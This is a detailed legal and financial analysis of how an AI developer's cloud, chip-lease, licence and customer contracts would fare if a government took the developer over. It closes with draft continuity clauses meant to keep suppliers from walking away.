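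Acceptable-use policies, which list what customers may not do on a provider's servers, are another common basis for interrupting service. The provider typically writes the policy and may be able to change it later. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave attaches CoreWeave's policy but does not list violating it as a reason for suspension. Material violations of several other attached documents count as material breaches, but the acceptable-use policy is not on that list. If one of OpenAI's users violates the policy, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to suspend that user.

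A new controller could break the acceptable-use policy in a provider's standard terms without changing anything technical. If the policy banned military uses and the state wanted the model for its armed forces, the provider could object to that use without mentioning the takeover.

CoreWeave's standard terms for its ARENA service require the customer to comply with sanctions and export controls. If the developer or its new managers failed to obey an export order in time, the developer could therefore breach its contract as well as trade law.

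### The companies that own the chips and buildings

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies own the assets, and many of them borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. A takeover could therefore unsettle companies that have no contract with Anthropic, such as the lenders.

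#### Who lends and who guarantees

In the largest known example, from October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own these assets and repay the loans, will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

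Senior lenders are providing about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the financing, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). They have first claim on the chips, ahead of Blackstone's loans. If Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations, Broadcom must pay up to about $43 billion under a guarantee to cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News.

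Suppose the vehicle is still owed $40 billion when Anthropic stops paying, and the chips sell for $20 billion. The guaranteed level is 72.5% of $40 billion, or $29 billion, so Broadcom pays $9 billion. The lenders lose $11 billion. If the senior loans still made up 69% of the total, the senior lenders would be owed $27.6 billion and would recover all of it.

The senior lenders could therefore accept a sale of the chips, while Broadcom and Blackstone would want Anthropic to keep paying, whoever owns it. Semafor compares such a guarantee to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment. A government that wanted to keep the chips in place might do best to reassure Broadcom first, because it has the most to lose if they sell at a low price.

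Broadcom has made a similar promise before, guaranteeing up to $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Google both sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, and the investment firm Apollo sponsors the vehicle, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Khaleej Times reports that the ratings agency Moody's considers Broadcom strong but has warned that several such deals in a short time would increase its risk.

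Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. Rijo reports that the interest is 9% a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt, and 13% during a "Breach Period". According to UA.News, the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

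A takeover could trigger these terms by accident. If the new controller withdrew models from sale, revenue could fall below the agreed level even if Anthropic paid every bill. On $10 billion of notes, a year's interest, compounded quarterly, would then rise from about $0.93 billion to about $1.36 billion. Conversion could also end the state's majority. If a government owned 51% of a company worth $1 trillion and Broadcom converted the full $42 billion at the discounted price, Broadcom would receive shares worth about $49 billion, and the state's stake would fall to roughly 48.6%.

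#### Landlords and power

Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that companies such as Fluidstack run for it. It commits to the building first and chooses the chips later. The Broadcom leases last five years, while some power and data centre arrangements last 20 years with annual price increases. Under these arrangements, Anthropic must make take-or-pay payments and cover fuel costs without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub. TeraWulf, for example, will lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

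When chips and buildings have different owners, the failure of either owner can stop the developer's work. If the landlord defaulted on its loan, its bank could take over the building. The bank might then be able to end Anthropic's lease, depending on local law and on whether the bank had signed a non-disturbance agreement, a common promise in property finance to leave a paying tenant in place. The leasing vehicle would still own the chips, but its lenders, though not at fault, would have no power over the landlord's bank.

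AI developers also depend on power contracts. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of one American data centre company's obligations to buy electricity, so it could have to pay the power supplier if that company stopped paying. Without the guarantee, the supplier might have no buyer and Anthropic might have no electricity.

An override on the developer's own contracts would bind its counterparties, the leasing vehicle and the landlord, but not necessarily their lenders, who might have separate rights to seize the chips or the building. This problem rarely arose with overrides in banking, because a bank's software supplier does not usually pledge the bank's servers to the supplier's own creditors.

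#### Chip makers and export controls

According to Tom's Hardware, Google designs the TPUs, Broadcom turns the design into one that a factory can make, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. The developer is usually not a party to the contract with TSMC. A stay on the developer's contracts would therefore not affect TSMC, which could give its production slots to other customers.

Export controls can stop chips from reaching a developer even if no one ends the supply contract. The 2023 US rules on advanced chips required a licence for exports to certain countries, and to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent was based in one of them. Under such rules, a change of owner can create a licence requirement even if the chips are still delivered to the same place. This would affect a takeover by a government that the US government distrusts. The rules might have little effect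 on a takeover by an allied government, unless the US government tightened them in response.

### Which contracts would probably survive

The next table applies these terms to two kinds of takeover, a majority share transfer and a transfer of the business to a new state-owned company. "Likely to survive" means the disclosed terms do not let the supplier leave because of the takeover, and the supplier has agreed to limits on leaving. "Open to exit" means the supplier could probably stop supplying lawfully, by giving notice or refusing consent. "Unknown" means the public terms do not settle the answer.

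The last column assumes that the contracts forbid transfer without consent, as AWS's published terms and most of Google's do. Large customers can negotiate exceptions, and Microsoft already grants one to its banking customers, so some of these contracts may be safer than the table suggests.

| Contract | Majority share transfer | Transfer to a new company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Unknown | Open to exit |
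| Anthropic's Broadcom leases | Likely to survive | Unknown |
| Anthropic with SpaceX | Open to exit | Open to exit |
| Anthropic with AMD and Nscale | Unknown | Open to exit |
| Anthropic with Lambda | $34.9 billion open to exit if Lambda has no facility lease; rest unknown | Open to exit |
| OpenAI with CoreWeave | Unknown, but no right to suspend | Unknown; CoreWeave must serve affiliates |
| OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and AMD | Unknown | Open to exit |

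The Broadcom leases have an unusual advantage if the business is transferred. Rijo reports that an Anthropic subsidiary owes the lease payments, so a new state-owned company could buy that subsidiary whole and the lessee would stay the same. Whether the leases would remain in force is unknown, because they might treat the sale as a default or require a guarantee from the old parent.

Of the roughly $660 billion in Anthropic's named contracts, about 24% would probably survive a share transfer and another 23% would be open to exit, counting the conditional part of the Lambda deal. The public terms are not enough to classify the remaining 52% or so. These percentages are rough because they mix minimum payments with ceilings, and one wrong assumption about a large contract would change them considerably.

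In the first months after a takeover, the SpaceX agreements would matter more than their share of the total suggests. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, they cost about $37 billion a year. That is more than the average yearly minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, although it may spend well above those minimums. SpaceX's share of the computing power would be smaller than its share of the spending if its capacity costs more per unit, as short-term capacity generally does. Even so, SpaceX is one of Anthropic's largest current sources of computing power, and its agreements are the easiest for a supplier to leave.

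## Software, patent, data and model licences

AI developers also license patented inventions, software and news archives from other companies. Licensed software is harder for its owner to cut off than a cloud service, because it usually keeps running without the owner's help once installed. But a licence is harder to transfer to a new company than a cloud contract. Anyone who runs the software without permission infringes the owner's copyright, and the owner can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the use.

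### Why a licence does not move with the business

In the United States, a company can generally transfer an ordinary contract unless the contract forbids it. But courts require the owner's consent to transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence (the kind an owner can grant to many users at once), even if the licence has no term on transfer.

The usual justification for this federal rule is that owners should choose who uses their work. In *Everex v. Cadtrak* (1996), the federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that if licensees could freely sell their patent licences, each could compete with the patent owner in the market for licences.

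Another appeals court applied the rule strictly in 2009. A metals company had licensed software from Cincom, and after internal mergers the user was a different legal entity, Novelis. The software had stayed on the same computer, but the court upheld a ruling that the reorganization had transferred the licence without permission. Novelis had to pay about $460,000, equal to the original licence fee.

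Novelis argued that nothing had been transferred under Ohio's merger law. The courts rejected this, and Lorman's *Licenses Do Not Automatically Transfer in the Merger or Sale* notes that many other US states use the same statutory wording. A government that moved a developer's business into a new state-owned company would make a much bigger change than Novelis did. It would need consent from each licensor, and any of them could charge for it.

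### Whether a new owner is a new licensee

If the state buys the developer's shares instead, the licensee remains the same company. Mergers are a harder case, and a state might use one to acquire every share without persuading every shareholder to sell. Faegre Drinker's *Will Your Intellectual Property Rights Survive Your Merger* distinguishes mergers in which the acquired company ceases to exist from "reverse" mergers, in which the buyer merges an empty subsidiary into the acquired company. The acquired company then survives as the buyer's subsidiary, and its contracts remain in its own name.

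Two courts have disagreed about whether a reverse merger transfers a licence. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), Oracle's competitor Sybase had used a reverse merger to acquire a company that held a licence to Oracle's software. A federal trial court in California held that the change in legal ownership transferred the licence, so the company needed Oracle's consent.

*Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013) reached the opposite result. The drug company Roche had a non-exclusive licence to diagnostic technology belonging to BioVeris, and in 2007 it bought BioVeris through a reverse merger. Two companies with disputed rights to the technology sued, arguing that the purchase breached a clause forbidding assignment "by operation of law" without their consent. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* recounts that in 2011 the Delaware court left open the possibility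 that they were right. In 2013 the court ruled for Roche because BioVeris owned the assets both before and after the merger.

Grossbauer (2013) notes in *Delaware Finds Reverse Triangular Mergers Aren't Assignments* that the court also declined to follow the California decision. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, the ruling confirmed deal lawyers' long-held assumption that a reverse merger resembles a share purchase.

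A state that bought a majority of a developer's shares would probably keep the developer's licences. A licensor could still sue for infringement in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and cite *SQL Solutions*. That is an old trial-court decision that does not bind other courts, and it concerned a merger rather than a share purchase. The buyer in that case also competed with the licensor, which a government rarely does. But a licensor that opposed military use of its software might argue that its choice of customer mattered.

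The more serious risk is an express change-of-control clause. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent* concludes that a ban on assignment gives a licensor only limited protection. A careful licensor would therefore add a separate term on changes of owner, so licences negotiated since the 2013 decision may well contain one.

An administrator or binding orders would also leave the licensee in place, so the consent rule would not apply.

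### Licences in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company can usually keep or sell its contracts, but section 365(c) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception where other law lets the counterparty refuse a new party. The exception covers most non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, because the consent rule lets the licensor refuse a new licensee. The Code's ban on ipso facto clauses has a matching exception.

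Under section 365(c), a bankrupt company "may not assume or assign" such a contract without consent. To assume a contract is to keep it and accept its obligations. Courts disagree about whether the word "or" matters when the company wants to keep the licence and has no plan to transfer it:

- Some appeals courts, including those covering Delaware and California, read the words literally. If the company could not transfer the licence to a stranger, it may not keep it either without the owner's consent.
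- Others ask whether the company is actually transferring the licence. In 1997 the appeals court for New England let the bankrupt Cambridge Biotech keep patent licences from Institut Pasteur, although the company's new owner would be a competitor of Pasteur.

Most large AI developers would probably file for bankruptcy in Delaware or California, where trying to keep a licence could cause them to lose it. In the 2009 rescue of General Motors, a new company owned mostly by the US Treasury bought the business out of bankruptcy. A new company that bought an AI developer in this way would need the consent of the developer's patent and software licensors even under the more generous reading of the law.

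Section 365(n) protects the licensee when it is the licensor that fails. In 1985 an appeals court held that a bankrupt company could reject a technology licence and so end the licensee's right to use the technology. Congress reversed that result in 1988. If a bankrupt licensor now rejects a licence, the licensee can choose between two courses:

- It can treat the licence as ended and claim damages.
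- It can keep its rights to the technology as it stood when the bankruptcy began. It must go on paying royalties and cannot deduct its losses from them. The licensor does not have to provide updates or support.

The protection covers patents, copyrights and trade secrets. It would help a developer whose software supplier went bankrupt, although a program without security updates might not be safe to use for long. It would also help companies that hold copies of models they license from a bankrupt developer. A customer that only sends questions to a model on the developer's servers would keep much less, because it depends on a continuing service.

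### How the US government can do without consent

The US government can avoid the consent rule for some intellectual property. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, an owner whose patent or copyright the government uses without a licence can sue only for "reasonable and entire compensation", in the Court of Federal Claims. According to a 2005 post by the copyright lawyer William Patry, reproduced by Knowledge Ecology International, a copyright owner cannot get an injunction or recover its legal fees.

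The copyright rule is broader than the patent rule in a way that would matter after a takeover. It expressly covers infringement by "a corporation owned or controlled by the United States". Its plain wording would let a government-owned developer use copyrighted software even in a chatbot it sold to consumers, and the copyright owner would have to seek payment from the government. The patent rule covers only use "by or for the United States". That would include work the developer did for the armed forces with the government's consent, but a patent owner could argue that it excludes consumer sales.

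Section 1498 does not define control, so a government that held 50% of a developer or directed it by orders could face the same arguments about control as under a supplier's contract. However, if the developer acted for the government and with its consent, the copyright rule would apply regardless of who owned the shares.

Compensation could be expensive. For copyrights, it includes at least the minimum statutory damages, ordinarily $750 per work. If a developer used 200,000 books without permission and a court applied that minimum to each, the government would owe $150 million.

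Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, such as a supplier's confidential chip designs. If the government took a secret, its owner could seek compensation under the Constitution, since the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But section 1498 gives the government no power to make the owner disclose it. Nor does it oblige a software company to provide the source code, updates, support or renewed licence key that a developer needs. The government would have to buy these or try to compel them with a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

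The section also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries. A state-owned American developer with servers in Ireland could still face an infringement suit there. Other governments have similar powers, such as Britain's "Crown use" of patents, but these also generally apply only within their own territory.

The table applies these rules to the licences a developer holds. It assumes American law and an anti-assignment clause, but no change-of-control clause.

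| What the licence covers | Majority share transfer | Transfer to a new state company | Whether section 1498 can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Usually continues | Needs consent | Yes, for use by or for the government |
| Installed software | Usually continues | Needs consent | Yes, but without support or updates |
| Trade secrets | Usually continues | Needs consent | No |
| News and data | Usually continues | Needs consent | Only for copyrighted works already in hand |
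| Open-source software | Continues | New company receives its own licence | Not needed |

### Software tools and open-source code

Tools offered to everyone on standard terms are the easiest to replace, because the new company can accept the same terms. The most important example is Nvidia's CUDA. Developers use it to write programs for Nvidia's chips, and it works only with those chips, according to a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report on AI partnerships. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers used it. The FTC also lists alternatives, including Triton, an open-source project that OpenAI first released.

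A licensor could cause more trouble over software or designs that a developer has licensed individually and built on. After Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up with an Arm licence, in 2021, the British chip designer Arm ended Nuvia's licence, demanded that Nuvia destroy the designs it had developed under that licence, and sued. Qualcomm largely won before a Delaware jury in December 2024, because its own Arm licence covered the chips, and a judge rejected Arm's remaining claim in 2025. Qualcomm spent three years in litigation despite having its own licence, which a government that took over a developer with custom chips might not have.

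Open-source licences cause the least difficulty because they are open to anyone who follows their terms, so a new state company could use the same code without asking. One such licence, the GPL, covers the Linux operating system, which most AI data centres run. In a 2009 opinion on Oracle's purchase of Sun, the Software Freedom Law Center, a legal group that supports open-source projects, explained that the GPL was meant to keep code free "no matter who came into ownership" of it. Under the GPL's third version, a company that acquires another's business automatically receives the licences that business had.

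These terms protect a developer's access to open-source code, but not to the paid support that often comes with it. A company that sells Linux support can still object to a new customer or decline to renew its contract.

### News and data licences

Publishers and websites sell AI developers the right to train on their content or to show it in answers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a 2024 agreement between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit disclosed the same year that it had data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

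Such announcements give the price and length of a licence but rarely mention rights on a change of control. They still suggest that expiry could matter more than termination. A three-year licence signed in early 2024 would end in early 2027, and a publisher that disliked the developer's new owner could decline to renew it.

The effect of losing a data licence depends on what the developer uses it for. A model already trained on a newspaper's archive does not need the archive to answer questions, and the end of the licence would not normally force the developer to retrain the model unless the contract required it. The loss would affect future models and products that quote current news. A developer that gets articles through a live feed would lose access as soon as the publisher closed the feed, even if section 1498 let the government copy the articles.

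A news publisher might also want to end its licence because it reports on the government and does not want a government-owned company to be a large customer or to decide how a chatbot summarizes its articles. An order to keep supplying news to the state could raise First Amendment objections that an order to supply servers would not.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

The most valuable known licence of this kind is from OpenAI to Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. A government that took over OpenAI would therefore acquire technology that Microsoft is also licensed to use.

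For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, which required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors.

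Such a clause could have given a new controller of OpenAI some power over Microsoft, because OpenAI would make the first declaration. The revised terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October limited that power by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

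Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential development methods, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This category included models meant only for internal use or research, but not the weights and architecture of other models, to which Microsoft kept its longer rights. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with others, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared.

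In February 2026 Microsoft said its licence to OpenAI's technology was still exclusive. The two companies ended that exclusivity when they amended the agreement on 27 April. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

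Willison reads those last words as the end of the AGI clause. That reading is convincing for the payments, and the main licence had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025. But the April announcement did not mention research rights or the expert panel, so a finding of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods and internal models.

#### What a new owner could change

Neither announcement mentions a right for Microsoft to terminate if control of OpenAI changes. However, court documents described by GeekWire show that Microsoft's 2019 investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the relevant capital, which gave it an effective veto. A Microsoft executive testified that these rights also covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

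That veto probably no longer exists. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in October 2025. By September 2026 its stake had fallen to 24%. Waters's *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the agreement gave the company rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control. He was defending Microsoft in a lawsuit over its influence on OpenAI, so he had reason to stress the distinction.

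If a state bought a majority of OpenAI's shares, the licence would continue and the state would inherit its costs. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the figure. At that rate, every $10 billion of sales would send $2 billion to Microsoft until the payments reached their cap or until the end of 2030. According to Infobae, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September for earlier business. If the new owner delayed this payment, it could give Microsoft a reason to suspend cloud services.

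Transferring OpenAI's technology to a new company might not free the state from Microsoft's licence. Under American law, a buyer of patents generally takes them subject to existing licences, and a signed, written copyright licence survives a later sale of the copyright. Whether copyright protects model weights is uncertain because they come from automated training. If only trade secret law protects them, Microsoft would have to rely more heavily on its contract, which the new company would not have signed. Microsoft could probably keep using the models it already had but might struggle to obtain new ones.

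The new controller could also keep new models internal. Microsoft's claim to them would then probably rest on its research rights, which end by 2030. A government that wanted to stop Microsoft from using existing models would have to negotiate with it or give it a direct order.

#### A licensee that can also hire the staff

Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, nearly hired its workforce too in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. GeekWire reports that within hours Microsoft had prepared papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of roughly $25 billion to match the pay and unvested shares of staff who moved. The board reinstated Altman days later. Had he and the staff left, OpenAI's directors would have controlled a company without most of its researchers, while Microsoft would have employed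 those researchers and kept rights to their earlier work.

The FTC describes deals of this type between Microsoft and Inflection, Amazon and Adept, and Google and Character.AI, in which the larger company reportedly licensed a start-up's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the start-up. Managers who expected an unwelcome state takeover could try a similar deal before it happened. The state would then get the shares and the original weights, but a competitor would have the same technology and the people who understood it.

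Other cloud providers besides Microsoft have rights of this sort. The FTC studied three cloud companies' partnerships with two developers, and Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* lists shared intellectual property relating to the developers' models among the partnerships' key terms. The cloud companies also received some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. A government taking over Anthropic would therefore need to find out what Google and Amazon may keep.

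### Customers and distributors

After the state acquires a majority of a developer's shares, the developer's customers keep the access they bought, and the state can change prices or permitted uses only as far as the contracts allow. Customers may also have the right to end their contracts. For example, a foreign bank that let an American company process confidential documents might use a termination-for-convenience clause once the US government owned that company.

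If the state moved the business to a new company, it would have to transfer the customer contracts too. Suppliers' standard terms often allow this without the customer's consent, as AWS's do, but large customers may have negotiated a veto. Distribution agreements with cloud companies are a greater concern because Anthropic gets so much of its revenue through them. A cloud company that could refuse the transfer could stop selling the developer's models without breaching its contract.

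Binding orders could put the developer in breach of its contracts. When the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, paying customers lost access. Whether they can claim compensation depends on their contracts, which commonly excuse a supplier that stops service to obey the law. They might have a stronger claim if an order covered only foreign users and the developer chose to cut off everyone.

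The state cannot recall models that the developer has already published. OpenAI released two models in August 2025 under the Apache licence, which gives every recipient an irrevocable right to use and modify them as long as they follow its terms. A new controller could stop publishing updates, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

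## Rewriting an AI developer's contracts to survive a takeover

A developer could settle most of these questions in advance by adding a few pages of continuity terms to its contracts. No AI developer has disclosed such terms, so the draft below adapts the clauses banks use, and the rest is inferred from the industrial takeovers and developers' disclosed contracts.

Only services that the developer could not quickly replace need these terms. For most developers, that means computing capacity, the chips and buildings that provide it, and a few software licences. Contracts for office software and most news licences can omit them, which leaves fewer suppliers to persuade.

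### The draft terms

#### What counts as a takeover

> A Takeover Event happens when the Authority acquires any shares or votes in the Customer, gains the right to choose its directors, moves its business to another company, appoints someone to run it, or gives it a binding order about who may run it or how it may use or supply its models. These events count regardless of the Customer's financial health. "Customer" includes any company that controls the Customer. The Authority is a public body of a country listed in the annex.

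The trigger is the government's own act, so the definition covers all six forms of takeover. The US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 would count because it determined who could use two models, but a tax demand would not. The list of countries, which follows the ISDA protocols, stops an unlisted state that seized a foreign subsidiary from using the developer's contracts for its own purposes.

A definition this broad also catches a 5% stake. Forbidding suppliers to leave over a 5% stake costs them little, but heavier duties would be unfair, and a developer could sell a government a token holding just to lock its suppliers in. The heavier duties therefore need a second step:

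> If the Authority controls the Customer's business or has transferred it, it may send the Supplier a Continuity Notice. The notice names the person now in charge and confirms that the Customer or its successor will pay the Supplier. The Supplier must comply with the notice even while disputing it.

The last sentence keeps the parties from arguing, while the servers are off, about whether exactly half of the votes amounts to control. A government that only gives orders might not send the notice, because it would not want to be responsible for the developer's bills. Suppliers would then be unable to cite the order as a reason to leave, but they would have no additional duties.

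#### No exit because of the takeover

> The Supplier may not end, suspend or slow the service, raise its price or demand new security because of a Takeover Event, an expected Takeover Event or the direct results of one. This applies whichever clause the Supplier relies on, in this contract or another.

This is a permanent override rather than a temporary stay because a cloud provider that is still being paid does not need the quick release that a swap dealer does. "Whichever clause" covers cross-default and material adverse change clauses, which a supplier could use to leave without citing the takeover. "Direct results" would cover a credit downgrade, or the higher interest on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom if revenue fell.

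The ban on suppliers leaving has to start before the takeover, because a supplier that hears one is coming could otherwise leave first. Similarly, under the British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021), a supplier's terms and prices should not change when a bank enters "stress", which comes before resolution.

Financing from suppliers is harder to include. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments tied to computing-capacity milestones, according to Mint, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the potential financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon together at $77 billion. It seems fair to hold a supplier to credit it has promised for its own bills, such as Broadcom's notes for chip rent. Requiring it to lend new cash to a company it no longer trusts is a much greater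 demand, and American bankruptcy law exempts loans from its ban on ipso facto clauses. The draft should therefore leave out new cash, and the developer should not count on receiving it.

#### Transfer to a named successor

> In a Continuity Notice, the Authority may transfer this contract to a successor, and the successor may later transfer it once more to a buyer. The Supplier agrees to both transfers now. The Authority must transfer all of the Supplier's contracts with the Customer or none of them. The successor takes over every duty, including unpaid bills and minimum purchases.

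The supplier needs to agree to two transfers because a state-owned successor may be temporary. The Bank of England, for example, can run a bridge bank for up to two years, or longer if certain legal conditions are met, and expects to sell it afterwards. A supplier that had agreed to only one transfer could veto that sale or charge for its consent.

The all-or-none rule comes from the law on swaps. Without it, a state could keep a cheap hosting contract and abandon an expensive one with the same company. The successor pays old bills in full because a solvent developer's supplier has no reason to accept a loss. Microsoft requires the same of its banking customers.

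#### Control of the accounts

> Within four hours of verifying a Continuity Notice, the Supplier must take instructions only from the person named in the notice, and must not delete any data without that person's consent. That person may withdraw any cancellation that the Customer sent in the previous 30 days.

The power to withdraw cancellations is a response to the cancelled orders at British Steel. The handover of accounts is modelled on the one Microsoft already promises to banks' regulators.

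A forged notice would be an effective way to steal model weights, so the supplier and the Authority need to exchange contact details and agree on a way to verify notices when the developer signs the contract. The Single Resolution Board already expects bank contracts to name contacts for formal notices.

#### Transition help

> If the contract ends within 24 months of a Continuity Notice, the Supplier must, if asked, keep providing the service on the same terms until those 24 months end and help move it elsewhere. This does not apply if the Supplier ended the contract under its safeguards.

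The period matches the Single Resolution Board's example and also suits the long lead times for AI computing. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so the 12 months that cloud companies now offer banks could run out before replacement servers arrived. Counting from the notice gives the supplier a known final date, whereas the Board's guidance seems to allow counting from the end of the contract.

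The draft departs from British practice on expiring contracts. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not expect contracts to continue past their normal end date, but a developer whose main contract expired two months after a takeover would need the same help as one whose supplier had cancelled.

#### Recognition under foreign law

> The Supplier accepts that the Authority's acts have the effects described in these terms, whichever country's law governs the contract, and that a court may order the Supplier to keep supplying. The Supplier accepts no wider powers.

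The bank version of this clause refers to an existing resolution law. No country has a takeover law for AI developers, so the contract has to contain the rules itself. The Financial Stability Board recommends the same for banks wherever no statute protects the contract. The clause's final sentence gives the supplier the certainty that ISDA's signatories lost in 2016, when the European Commission proposed longer pauses. The agreement to a court order matters because a court might otherwise award only damages, which would not keep the model running. Such a clause does not bind judges, but they often give it weight.

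#### The supplier's safeguards

The supplier keeps five rights:

- **Payment.** It may ask for a month's fees in advance, and may suspend service if a bill remains unpaid five business days after a written warning. The customer must pay any disputed sum into a neutral account.
- **Security.** It may isolate systems that threaten its other customers, for as long as the threat lasts.
- **Law.** It may stop whatever its own law forbids, including under export controls and sanctions. It must keep the rest running, tell the Authority at once and apply for a licence if one is available.
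- **Use.** It may refuse uses that its published policy banned for all customers before the takeover, without withdrawing the rest of the service.
- **Other breaches.** It may end the contract for a serious breach that has nothing to do with the takeover, after allowing 30 days to fix it.

The exception for the supplier's legal duties is also the largest gap in the draft. If the US government forbade an American cloud company to serve a developer under European control, the company would have to stop, as Gazprom did in 2022. The draft can narrow this gap by letting the supplier stop only under a binding legal demand.

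### Additions for clouds, chips and licences

#### Cloud contracts

A cloud company could keep its promise not to suspend service and still give the developer slower machines or a lower place in the queue. The contract should therefore set a minimum capacity for each type of chip. When capacity runs short, the cloud company should cut the developer's supply by no more than it cuts that of its other large customers.

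Some suppliers have set aside whole sites for one developer. Amazon's Rainier campus is used only to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deal with SpaceX began with all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A contract for such a site can name the building and the machines, forbid the supplier to swap them, and let the Authority bring in its own operator if the supplier stops work. A contract for shared servers can guarantee only an amount of capacity.

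The same terms should cover the agreements under which cloud companies resell the developer's models.

#### Chips and buildings

A promise from the company that leases out the chips gives little protection if that company's lenders can seize them. The lenders should sign a direct agreement with the developer in which they accept a successor as tenant and leave the chips in place while it pays the rent. Any guarantor should sign too, because a change to the main contract that it has not approved can generally release it from the guarantee. Broadcom, for example, has guaranteed much of the financing for Anthropic's chips, and lenders that feared losing that guarantee would have good reason to refuse a successor.

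The successor also needs the developer's place in the queue for chips not yet made, so the supplier should promise not to give those delivery dates to anyone else. If a company like Broadcom orders the chips from the factory, it would have to promise to keep ordering them for the developer.

Where a developer leases chips, buildings and power separately, as Anthropic has begun to do, the whole cluster is guaranteed to keep running only for as long as the shortest commitment lasts. If the chip lessor agreed to 24 months and the power supplier to six, the developer could count on only six months of operation. All the contracts for a site should use the same trigger and end date.

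Anthropic's software can spread work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News. That makes replacement capacity easier to use, but not easier to find.

#### Licences

American courts will not let a company transfer an ordinary software or patent licence without the owner's consent, but the owner can consent in advance. The licence should permit transfer to any successor named in a Continuity Notice and entitle that successor to updates, support and working licence keys. The old and new companies may both need the software for some months, so the licence should allow both to use it without a second fee.

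Licensors will want a limit in return. The successor should be able to use the software only for the business it took over, so that the rest of the government does not get it free.

### Contracts that a supplier can end without a reason

The ban on ending a contract because of a takeover does not restrain a supplier like SpaceX, which from early 2027 can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without saying why, even if a takeover is the reason. Infobae reports that Elon Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen.

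A supplier's motive is hard to prove, so the simplest answer is to delay every unexplained notice:

> If a notice that gives no reason has not yet taken effect when the Authority sends a Continuity Notice, it takes effect no earlier than 12 months after the Continuity Notice. From the day the notice would otherwise have taken effect, the Supplier receives the market price if that is higher. This replaces the 24-month transition period for any contract that the Supplier can end without a reason or that ran for less than a year in total.

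This covers notices sent in the weeks before a takeover as well as afterwards. The last sentence stops suppliers from avoiding the rule by switching to monthly contracts and declining to renew them.

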